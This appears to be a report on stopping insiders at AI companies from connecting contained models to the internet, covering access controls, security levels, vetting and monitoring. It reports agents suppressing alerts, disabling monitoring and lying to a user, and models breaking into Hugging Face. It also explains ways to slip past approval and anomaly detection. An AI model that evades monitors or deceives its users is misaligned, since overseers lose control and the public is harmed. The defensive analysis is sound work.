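A company can stop most one-person attempts if the people who run a model can't change the network and nobody can change the network alone. These controls don't stop an employee who is allowed to talk to the model from acting on its answers. They also do little if the boundary already has a hole in it, as several did in 2026.

### One request, step by step

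Suppose a researcher is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox with no internet access. She asks the network team to let the sandbox reach one outside address, which she says holds a dataset. In fact, she rents the server at that address, and it will forward the model's orders to a trading account. The controls on such a request are standard, and most appear in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts.

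*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access that their current work needs. The researcher's account lets her start the model, question it and read the results. It doesn't let her edit firewall rules, so she has to ask somebody else. If it did, she could open the route to the internet herself and bypass the later checks. People tend to accumulate permissions as they change teams, so RAND wants security teams to keep removing those they no longer need.

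A company can also make access expire. RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to a model's weights, and the same rule could apply to network exceptions. If exceptions lasted two weeks, a scheme as long as the 57-day Kalshi trial would need five approvals, each with a new excuse. Expiry is much less effective against someone who needs the model for one afternoon.

With *multi-party authorisation*, the system won't apply the new firewall rule until a second person approves it. A careful approver would ask why the researcher needs a live connection when the network team could copy the dataset into the sandbox for her, and she has no good answer. The software has to enforce the approval requirement, because a written policy only restrains people who mean to follow it. RAND warns about ways to bypass the requirement, such as a feature that forces a change through or a second way to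 edit the same files. An emergency override for engineers on call at night could be another.

The firewall should block outbound traffic by default and let through only what somebody has approved. If somebody then forgets to add a rule, the model stays contained, whereas it would be connected on a network that allows traffic by default. But a firewall mostly checks where traffic is going and can't determine its purpose. If the approver allows a connection to the researcher's server, that server can pass the model's traffic on to anywhere, even though it is the only address the model can reach directly.

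An air gap leaves her no rule to change, so the company depends instead on locked doors, guards and searches for devices.

*Separation of duties* means that different people run the models, run the network and keep the logs. Without it, one engineer could open a route to the internet on Friday, use it all weekend and delete the record on Monday. When the duties are separated, a network engineer can open a route but has no permission to give the model a task. That takes a researcher, who can't open a route, and neither of them can edit the logs. They could still collude, as the three men convicted at Sarov did.

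The researcher could also drop the request and copy the model's answers from her screen. None of these controls would detect this, but she would not have the advantages of a live connection.

### How much is a second approver worth?

Suppose that 1% of the people who request and approve network changes are corrupt, meaning that they would open a route for money. If the two people involved in a request are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is

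0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, so the second approver has made the company 100 times safer. But colleagues aren't independent. If the researcher's corruption makes her approver's 20% likely, the chance is

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

That is 0.2%, or one in 500. It is 20 times the first figure and still a fifth of the figure with no second approver.

Both percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a link. Someone who needs a partner will look for one, and colleagues may share the same pressures and grievances.

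Even if approvers are independent of each other, it matters who chooses which one reviews a request. Suppose there are 20 approvers, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99²⁰, about 18%. A corrupt researcher who could find a corrupt approver would succeed almost as often as in the 20% case. She would have to sound people out first, and an honest approver might report her. Still, a company can easily take the choice away from her by having the system pick an approver at random from another team.

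Honest approvers who don't read requests are probably a bigger problem than corrupt ones. If honest approvers approve 30% of bad requests, a corrupt researcher with a randomly chosen approver would get her request approved about 31% of the time, and corrupt approvers account for only one percentage point of that. Requiring a second signature may still deter her, because she has to give a false reason in writing under her own name.

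### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offers them as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a complete standard. The table lists the measures that matter most against insiders.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect insiders |
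|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, using a few fixed roles; a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Physical security keys for sensitive work; logs that nobody can edit; removal of unneeded permissions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two approvals for changes to sensitive code; no permanent access; limits on how many people can reach the weights; thorough screening every six months for people with sensitive access |
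| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that controls access to the weights; no physical access for one person, or even two, without further approval; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone; several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network |

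SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 could therefore have guarded data centres, encrypted weights and regular outside reviews without having planned for a dishonest employee. SL3 is the first level designed to stop one. Its recommendations also include hiring an elite outside team to attack the company's systems and giving that team an employee's login, so that the test covers insiders.

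At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a system that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 people could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. If each person poses a 0.1% risk per year, the earlier head-count calculation gives a 2% chance of at least one case in a year among 20 people and a 39% chance among 500.

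These limits protect the weights, but someone can connect a model to the internet without accessing the weights. The limits don't restrict how many people can query the model or change the network around it. RAND's two-approval rule is more useful here because its definition of sensitive work includes editing configuration files that affect the system's security, which would presumably cover editing a firewall rule.

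The 24-hour delay at SL4 is meant to stop an outside attacker who takes over several employees' computers and uses them to propose and approve a change before anyone wakes up. It would also help against two corrupt colleagues, because it gives a third person time to see and block the change. A company could use the same delay for network changes.

### The 2026 SL5 standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and government security specialists, is trying to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

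The personnel rules give every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everybody fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. People at the top two levels and their referees also go through interviews. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

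The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND's SL3 has a shorter interval of six months, but Thiergart and colleagues also want continuous monitoring. They concede that a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and they list whether private vetting is enough as an open question.

The access rules require two people to authorise critical operations, and for any operation on the weights at least one must be a top-level custodian. The draft also reproduces official US guidance that organisations should consider rotating this duty to make collusion harder. Custodians can enter the protected areas without an escort, but everyone else, including suppliers and staff one level down, must have a custodian beside them throughout. Two authorised people must be there at all times. Interlocking doors stop anyone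 from slipping in behind a colleague. The rooms contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

The company develops, trains and internally uses its protected models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and transfers that would exceed the limit have to go on an encrypted disk. Researchers can run unreviewed code only in confined environments outside the enclaves. Data from outside the network waits in a separate staging area until it passes screening.

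This would leave the researcher with the rented server very few options. She would have no firewall exception to request, and she couldn't plug in a modem without at least one other person seeing it. The encrypted links between the company's sites might be a better route, if she could get at the equipment that runs them. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series on each link, made by different companies. That protects against a flaw in one product, but a single administrator could still manage both devices unless the company also divides that job between people.

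The draft also requires far more than a company needs to stop one greedy employee, because it is meant mainly to defend against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The company's own security chief or a site security manager certifies that the buildings meet the requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

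### Why a limit on theft doesn't stop a connection

RAND's report deals only with someone stealing, copying or imitating the weights. A company can do a lot to prevent theft by limiting how much data leaves, but a connected model needs to send only short messages.

Sending one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) out over a 10-megabit-a-second connection takes about nine days. Sending a five-kilobyte instruction, about a page or two of text, takes four milliseconds. The table compares that connection speed with two limits from RAND's report.

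| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | One five-kilobyte instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 4 milliseconds |
| 5% of the weights' size a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 3 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for SL3 | 285 years | 45 seconds |

At 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing the weights would take far too long. But a connected model could still send 80 instructions an hour if each took five kilobytes. The agents in the Kalshi trial each made at most four decisions an hour, so that would be enough for 20 agents.

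To stop even one such agent, the company would have to lower the limit further, to less than 20 kilobytes an hour, which is only a few pages of text. Researchers need to read their own results, so this would make ordinary work impossible. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such a cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. An agent's instructions are about the same size as those outputs.

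One of the interfaces that RAND recommends for everyday use of a model accepts and returns only text. This helps protect against theft because the weights are hard to extract through it. But an agent can trade shares or serve customers using only text, so this restriction would not stop an insider from connecting the model to do that work.

Limits meant to prevent theft still reduce the damage from a connection. A connected model couldn't send out a copy of itself quickly enough to be useful, so the company could end the incident by cutting the connection. A limit of 80 answers an hour would also make it impractical to sell access to hundreds of customers. An air gap does more, because it blocks small messages as well as large files.

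### Boundaries that failed without an insider

No insider is known to have connected a model to the internet for money in the incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the misconfigured evaluations at other companies. Requiring a second person to approve changes wouldn't have helped in cases where nobody had requested a change.

RAND's report includes configuration mistakes in its list of 38 ways to attack an AI company, so this kind of failure was foreseeable. But knowing about the problem isn't enough to prevent it. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, now runs Irregular, the testing firm that mistakenly gave models internet access.

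Accidental holes in a model's containment make an insider's job easier. An engineer who notices one can use it without anyone's approval or sell the information. Someone might also bribe the engineer just to leave it unreported. If the company finds the hole later, the engineer can say she missed it, which would be easy to believe after the incidents of 2026.

An insider who is only allowed to prompt a model like the ones that broke into Hugging Face could perhaps tell it to find a way onto the internet itself, and the limits on her own account wouldn't stop it. The logs would record her instruction, but the model might be online before anyone read them. Least privilege therefore has to apply to the model's permissions as well as to hers.

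A company can find many of these holes by constantly testing for them. At SL4, RAND suggests putting software inside the protected system that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, along with a team that looks for ways out by hand. RAND intends this as a test for theft, but it would also reveal a connection that someone left open, by accident or on purpose. The alerts should go to people who don't run the network, since otherwise a corrupt network engineer could ignore them. The software seems cheap enough to use well before SL4.

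RAND also recommends several independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. A sandbox protected only by a firewall has one layer, so one wrong setting can connect the model to the internet.

### What the controls cost

The usual objection to these controls is that they slow research, and a company that slows down may lose to a faster rival. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The experts were just as divided over limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate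 work.

Two-person approval costs much less than an air gap. If 500 researchers each make one network request a week and an approver spends ten minutes on each one, the approvals take about 83 hours a week. That is about two full-time jobs, which a large AI company can easily afford.

Delays are a bigger problem. A researcher who loses a day waiting for permission to download software will be tempted to get around the rule, as Babcock and colleagues feared. Approvers who receive 100 requests every working day may stop reading them. Badly run controls could therefore cause more unapproved connections than they prevent.

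The best response is to make requests rare by putting what researchers need inside the boundary. OpenAI's offline store of web pages does this for training. RAND argues that safer interfaces would let many people work with a model without direct access to its weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and sending out only the results. A company could also approve common destinations in advance, if nobody can use them to relay traffic elsewhere.

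An air gap would still make research harder. Steven Adler objected that researchers would in effect have to move into the data centres. The draft standard partly addresses this by allowing the isolated network to include an office in San Francisco, joined to the data centre by encrypted links. But the office would need radio shielding and normally couldn't have windows, and researchers couldn't bring in their phones. Training one model across several sites might also become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could work around this by carrying updates between sites on disks once a day.

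They think a company would accept such costs when it is close to automating AI research, because it would then earn more from using a model internally than from selling it to customers. They want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This reply depends on that forecast, and a company that still relies on sales to customers has much less reason to agree.

A company probably doesn't need an air gap to get most of the available protection against an employee who wants extra income. If it blocks outbound traffic by default, requires a second approver from another team, and denies network staff access to the logs, the employee would have to find an accomplice or an existing security hole. Air gaps and shielded buildings are mainly for stopping states, though they would also make such holes much rarer.

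## Which personnel rules reduce the motive?

Few personnel rules reduce the motive. Helping staff with debt and settling grievances early can, but most other rules only make a scheme harder to hide or keep going. Those rules still matter, because access controls can't stop every insider. The evidence comes mostly from banks, fraud investigators and the American nuclear weapons programme.

### Before hiring

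A background check looks for past wrongdoing, such as theft from an earlier employer, and most people who defraud their employers would pass one. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked fraud investigators among its members to each describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The 2,402 cases came from 143 countries and territories, and the median loss was $104,000. Employers had run a background check on the perpetrator in 64% of cases, and 88% of those checks had raised no concerns. The other 12% had raised concerns, but the employer hired the person anyway.

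These figures leave out people who were denied a job because of a check, so they don't show that checks are useless. But 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with fraud, so even a perfect search of criminal records would have found no earlier fraud by them. Employers also did not refer 46% of the cases to law enforcement, so many of those perpetrators could presumably pass the next company's check with a clean record.

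Some people become dishonest only after years in the job. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, give the example of Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years at a Russian plant, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from it in 1992.

### Outside work, investments and bets

Rules on outside interests require staff to disclose second jobs, companies they own and large investments. These rules address the most common motive in the AI company cases, which is to get a better job or have one's own company. A dishonest employee can hide these interests. Linwei Ding, for example, did not tell Google about either of his Chinese companies. The rules still help because the company can dismiss an employee for failing to disclose an interest, without having to prove what the employee did with a model.

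An employer may know about someone's interest without knowing what it might lead them to do. According to Bunn and Sagan, the best available evidence suggests that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine and received patent-related fees, which an attack might increase. He also seems to have wanted more funding for his field and more respect from colleagues. A contractor who owned shares in a firm that sells containment tools could likewise profit from a well-publicised escape, even if the model earned nothing.

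A complete ban on outside income might backfire. An engineer who can build a forecasting business at home on a public model has a lawful way to earn extra money, and a ban removes it. It seems better to require approval and refuse it only when the work conflicts with her job.

Rules on trading and betting make it harder to profit from a model's answers. But a rule meant to protect company secrets, such as OpenAI's ban on betting with confidential information, might not clearly cover someone who asks a contained model which retailer's shares to buy. A company that wants to prevent this should ban staff from using anything a contained model produces to trade or bet. It could also require people who work with such models to register their brokerage and betting accounts and get approval before each trade.

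The obvious way to evade trading rules is to use a relative's account or a pseudonymous wallet, though doing so makes it harder for an employee to claim that she misunderstood the rules. Trading rules won't deter someone willing to commit crimes such as taking bribes or stealing cryptocurrency.

### Vetting people again

Debts and grudges can develop long after hiring. Only about 10% of the perpetrators in ACFE's survey had been with their employer for less than a year. Those who had stayed more than ten years caused a median loss of $200,000, four times the median for those in their first year.

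The oldest system of repeat checks in these sources is the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which covers people who handle nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. Its rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). An official reads each candidate's background investigation, personnel file and medical evaluation, interviews the candidate in person, and decides whether they are reliable enough. Everyone takes drug tests, and some people in nuclear command and control also face random lie-detector tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025).

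The programme repeats the background investigation every five years. If a gambling problem starts at a random point between two investigations, it will go unexamined for two and a half years on average. The typical fraud in ACFE's survey lasted only 12 months before anyone detected it. The 13-month interval that the draft SL5 standard proposes for the most sensitive jobs would reduce the average wait to six and a half months, and RAND's six-month interval would reduce it to three.

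The PRP tries to close this gap by requiring the official to observe people frequently and staff to report their own and their colleagues' problems. But people may not report problems when nobody gains from it. Bunn and Sagan describe Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, the army wanted to keep psychiatrists, and he was about to move to another base, where his supervisors would no longer have to deal with him. Hasan wasn't after money, but the manager of an AI researcher who is hard to replace has similar reasons to write a favorable review.

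Vetting also works badly on people who understand it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow partly for money, avoided moves within the bureau that would have required a lie-detector test. He also searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Staff who run an AI company's vetting therefore need somebody else to vet them.

### Two weeks away from the job

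Banks make people in sensitive jobs take leave because many frauds need constant attention. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), revised in October 2025, calls for at least two consecutive weeks. According to BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, the manual of the FDIC, another American bank regulator, sets the same minimum on the grounds that someone embezzling a large sum usually has to be present to alter records and answer questions.

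Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank that sends an employee on holiday also cuts off her remote access and stops colleagues from carrying out her instructions. Somebody else does her daily work, and she stays away long enough for all her pending transactions to clear. Small banks can rotate people between jobs instead. If a manager grants an exception, the bank has to record it and tell its internal auditors.

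When an employee at an AI company goes on leave, her substitute might be the first person to ask why a test sandbox sends traffic to an unfamiliar server. But unlike an embezzler's false accounts, which usually need regular attention, a connected model can run unattended, so her scheme might continue while she is away if the substitute only handles new requests. The company could avoid this by suspending the network exceptions she manages when her leave starts, until the substitute has found a current reason for each one.

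Leave will often fail to expose short schemes. Suppose each engineer takes one two-week break a year, at a time unrelated to any scheme. A connection lasting 57 days, like the Kalshi trial, has about a 19% chance of overlapping with the break. The chance is about 45% for one lasting five months, like the mining at Sarov. Engineers who pick their own dates can plan around them, so the company should choose at least some of the dates. Leave won't catch an engineer who memorised an answer in one afternoon. It also fails if the substitute is an accomplice, and 49% of the cases in ACFE's survey involved more than one perpetrator, though some of the accomplices were customers or suppliers.

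### Help with debt and distress

Helping an employee pay a debt can remove her motive for a crime. In ACFE's survey, 29% of perpetrators had shown signs of financial difficulty and 39% had lived beyond their means. Living beyond one's means would be hard to spot at an AI company, where an expensive purchase may only mean that an employee's shares have vested. Neither figure comes with a comparison group of honest employees, so a company can't use them to identify who is dangerous.

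People will admit to a debt only if they don't expect to lose their jobs over it. The PRP manual treats heavy debt and unexplained wealth as warning signs, but also tells officials to consider whether the person has sought counselling, tried in good faith to repay, or got into trouble through something like a divorce or a medical emergency. An official can suspend someone from nuclear duties for up to three months, extendable to a year, without starting to remove them from the programme. An earlier instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), states that losing certification is not a punishment.

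An AI company could do the same by moving an engineer in trouble to work without access to contained models, on full pay. It could also lend her money. A modest loan to the engineer with a gambling debt due on Friday would be a small risk for the company because she has $2.2 million in unvested shares. If she had to repay it even after a dismissal, the loan would not reduce what she could lose by getting caught. A loan could make an addiction worse, though, so the company should probably combine it with treatment.

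None of this helps with an employee who has no debts but wants to be as rich as a colleague. Grievances may be easier to address. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, praise for good work, and dealing with bullying managers. They say these measures are neither very difficult nor expensive, but admit that nobody knows how much resentment contributes to the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

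### Leaving the company

Removing access when employees leave takes away an opportunity just when they have least to lose. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Access should also end when an employee transfers. In the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), certification ends automatically when someone moves to a job that doesn't require it.

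Closing a departing engineer's account may not be enough. The saboteurs in that study had often created ways into the system that their employers didn't know about. Before she leaves, the company should also change any shared passwords she knows and review the firewall exceptions and automated jobs she set up. Someone else should take over each one or shut it down. Otherwise, a connection she opened could still be earning her money months after she opened it.

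A former employee could still sell a description of a weak point in the network, so the company has to fix the weak points she knew about. The company also controls the timing of a departure only when it dismisses somebody, and an employee who plans to resign can finish her scheme first, as Ding did.

### What the fraud survey can prove

ACFE compares losses at organisations that had a particular control with losses at those that didn't. These are its results for four measures that concern staff:

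| Measure | Share of cases where the employer had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory leave or job rotation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 and 12 months |
| Fraud training for employees | 67% | $85,000 | $141,000 | 12 and 15 months |
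| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |

ACFE writes that all 18 anti-fraud controls it studied were associated with smaller losses and faster detection, but its figures show that fraud lasted just as long at organisations with employee support programmes as at those without them.

In ACFE's figures, losses are 49% lower at organisations with compulsory leave and 50% lower at those with a code of conduct. It is hard to believe that a document halves losses on its own. More likely, employers with a code are better run in other ways. ACFE looks at each control separately, so its figure for one control can include the effect of others. The 18 reductions cannot all be real and independent, because an organisation with every control would then lose less than one five-thousandth as much as an organisation with none.

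Employer size is another possible explanation for the gap in losses, but probably a minor one. Compulsory leave or rotation was in place in 32% of cases at organisations with at least 100 employees and only 8% at smaller ones, but the median loss at the smallest organisations was $126,000, not far above the $100,000 to $123,000 at larger ones.

The survey also includes only frauds that were discovered, which can distort the comparison. For example, a group of five companies with compulsory leave and a group of five without might each suffer frauds of $20,000, $40,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. If leave exposes all five frauds, the median loss is $100,000. If the other group never discovers its two smallest frauds, its median is $200,000. Leave appears to have halved the typical loss, although both groups lost the same amount. Finding more frauds is still useful, but it is a different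 benefit from making them smaller.

Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the figures can't show whether a rule stopped anybody from trying. For compulsory leave, the banks' explanation of how it works is better evidence than the 49%. Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, so their cases show how vetting can go wrong but not how often.

### Should checks depend on nationality?

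Vetting can be unfair, and it may drive away researchers the company needs. Both risks are greatest when a company treats people as suspects because of where they come from. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, faced charges of stealing weapons designs to share with China. Prosecutors never proved this in court, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

The 1984 murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is probably the best argument for considering origin, but it doesn't apply well to AI researchers. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because she did not want to seem to discriminate, and two of them killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for political reasons. The guards' religion mattered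 because of a particular, violent conflict with the person they were guarding. A researcher's nationality gives no comparable reason to think she would connect a model to the internet for money.

The usual reply is that checks should depend on a person's access. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) does this. People with access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them hold "critical" positions, people with access alone hold "controlled" ones, and clerks and cooks without access need no certification. But the program isn't based purely on access, because everyone in it must be a US citizen, according to President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*.

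For the money motive, the reply seems right. Suppose 150 of the 500 people with access are foreign nationals, and they are no more likely than anyone else to give in. Excluding them would reduce the risk by 30%, the same as excluding 150 people at random. Even if they were twice as likely to give in, excluding them would leave 54% of the risk. Limiting access to 20 people, whatever their nationality, would reduce the risk by 96% if everyone were equally likely to give in.

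Nationality may also matter because a foreign government could threaten an employee's relatives, and because someone who can move to a country that won't extradite her has less to fear from prosecutors. But a company can ask everyone with the same access about threats, foreign offers and plans to move. Relatives who live in the same country as the employee are vulnerable too. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers to force the managers to help open a vault, and stole £26 million.

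Checks based on conduct might also be easier to act on. Some officers who worked with Hasan feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. These officers would have had less reason to hesitate if the army had consistently acted whenever anyone expressed support for violence.

Limiting checks to staff with sensitive access doesn't make the checks less intrusive, but fewer people have to go through them. Suppose one researcher in ten would rather leave than show the company her bank records. The company would lose 300 researchers if it checked 3,000, but only ten if it checked 100, and it could offer those ten other work. The one-in-ten figure is invented. The people with the most sensitive access may also be the hardest to replace.

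The group also has to be small. The PRP limits its positions to the minimum the work requires and reviews the need for each one every year. When it removes someone, it gives them written reasons within 15 working days, and a second official reviews the decision. An AI company could adopt both practices without asking staff about their place of birth.

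## Can monitoring find the person in time, and at what cost?

Vetting and access controls will miss some people, so companies also monitor what their staff and models do. Monitoring can find an unapproved connection quickly. It is much worse at picking out a dishonest employee, and it can frighten the colleagues who might have reported her.

### What a company can watch

The researcher who wants to connect a model to her rented server could leave traces in at least four places:

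- She asks for access to a model, or for a network exception, that her project doesn't need.
- Her sandbox normally contacts three internal services. It starts sending short messages to a new address every 15 minutes, including at four in the morning.
- Her project uses far more computing than its results can explain.
- Her prompts to the model are about share prices or smart contracts.

*Anomaly detection* means looking for behaviour that departs from a normal pattern, without a list of forbidden acts. The software can base that pattern on a person's own past behaviour. If a researcher averages 40 prompts a day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 prompts is five standard deviations above her average. The software can also compare her with her peers. If everyone on her team sent about 90 prompts that day because of a deadline, she doesn't stand out from them.

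Each comparison has a weakness that the other partly covers. Someone who starts a scheme in her first week has no honest record for comparison. Someone more patient can raise her own baseline gradually. Suppose the software raises an alarm when a day's computing use is 50% above her average for the previous 30 days. If she increases her use by 2% a day, she will never be more than about 34% above that average, but after 100 days she will be using seven times as much as when she began. A comparison with her peers would catch this, unless she is the only person who does her kind of work.

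Researchers do unusual things as part of their job. A sandbox is much more predictable because it should contact the same few services every day, so it makes sense to monitor it first. A single question to a model doesn't change activity totals, so someone would have to read the prompt and find it odd.

### Who controls the logs

Under separation of duties, a separate team keeps the logs out of reach of the engineers who run the network. Those engineers must also be unable to pause the monitoring, because anything they did during the pause would go unrecorded. Each machine should send its records directly to the separate team's store, which should accept new records but no changes to old ones. Each record can also contain a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting a record leaves a detectable mismatch. An alarm should also go off if a machine that normally reports every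 minute stops reporting.

The models must not control the logs either. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI found in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two disclosed instances of models doing this during tasks, in one of which GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. An insider could ask such a model to switch off the monitor, or blame the model for a gap in the logs she made herself.

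Logs don't help when nobody monitors the system. In an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), members of Congress asked OpenAI about reports that it tested models on a separate system "not monitored by default". If the reports were right, the models with the fewest safeguards may have had the least supervision.

A separate team protects the logs from an engineer but not from the company's management. In September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released its logs of the Hugging Face break-in.

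### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff and two of them are dishonest. A detector catches 90% of dishonest staff and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which sounds accurate. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two dishonest people and about 20 of the 1,998 honest ones. The chance that a flagged person is dishonest is therefore

1.8 / (1.8 + 20) ≈ 8%

or about one in twelve. The problem is the *base rate*, meaning how common dishonesty is to begin with. There are so many honest employees that 1% of them far outnumber all the dishonest ones. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 1,100.

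A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the company checks everyone flagged for strange prompts against the network records, with the same error rates as the first check. The table shows the results if the two checks are independent and if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

| Method | Dishonest people flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
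|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Two independent checks | 1.62 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Two checks that share half their false alarms | 1.62 | 10 | 14% |

With the extra check, the company misses slightly more of the dishonest people. It is also hard to make the checks independent of each other. A researcher's unusual but legitimate project may require strange prompts, a lot of computing and a new network route, so two programs that measure strangeness would both flag her. Asking her manager whether the project exists is probably a better check than buying another program.

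The calculation covers only one pass. If the company ran the single detector every month and each month's errors were independent, the detector would raise about 240 false alarms a year and flag 11% of honest staff at least once. A flag should therefore lead to a discreet review of the records, not a dismissal.

### How insiders come to light

People find more fraud than software does. In ACFE's 2026 survey, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and so helped uncover roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Most of the other tips came from customers and suppliers.

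Tips uncovered 42% of the frauds in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* and 43% in *Occupational Fraud 2024*, and they have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996. All these figures exclude frauds that nobody discovered.

Colleagues may also notice changes in a person that software can't measure. ACFE reports that 84% of perpetrators in the 2026 survey had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. But treating every such sign as a reason for suspicion would run into the base-rate problem again. If 30% of honest employees also showed one, which is a guess, a company of 2,000 would suspect about 600 honest people and fewer than two dishonest ones. A tip is more useful when it describes something specific, such as a firewall exception that nobody can explain.

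It is less clear that tips would expose someone who connected a model to the internet. Few people read a network setting, whereas many colleagues and suppliers may see a false invoice. Customers would notice nothing unless the model harmed them. Tips are also slow, since the typical fraud in ACFE's survey ran for a year. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

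Automatic monitoring has a better chance of being fast enough, but it failed in July. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt" the attack in real time. OpenAI has since built new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). That would have left plenty of time to cut the connection if somebody had been on duty to respond.

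The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test, and replaying one attack doesn't measure how many false alarms the monitors raise in an ordinary week. The attackers were models, and a human insider might leave subtler traces. A more realistic test would give the outside team that RAND recommends an employee's login. The team could open a harmless connection on the live network without warning, and the company could count the hours and false alarms before somebody noticed.

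Early warnings don't help if managers ignore them. Constantin reports on a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing The New York Times, say that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the break-in. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### Error or excuse?

When monitoring finds an open connection, the company still has to work out whether someone opened it on purpose. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

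There is no evidence that any of these incidents was deliberate. But in a company with 80 accidents, one more unexplained connection looks like the 81st. If one of them were in fact deliberate, an investigator who called every case an accident would be right almost 99% of the time, and would miss the only one that mattered here. Investigators need records that look different in the two cases:

| Record | Points towards an error | Points towards a deliberate connection |
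|---|---|---|
| The request for the change | A true reason that fits the project | A false reason, or no request at all |
| The history of the setting | The same mistake on many machines | A change on one machine, reversed after use |
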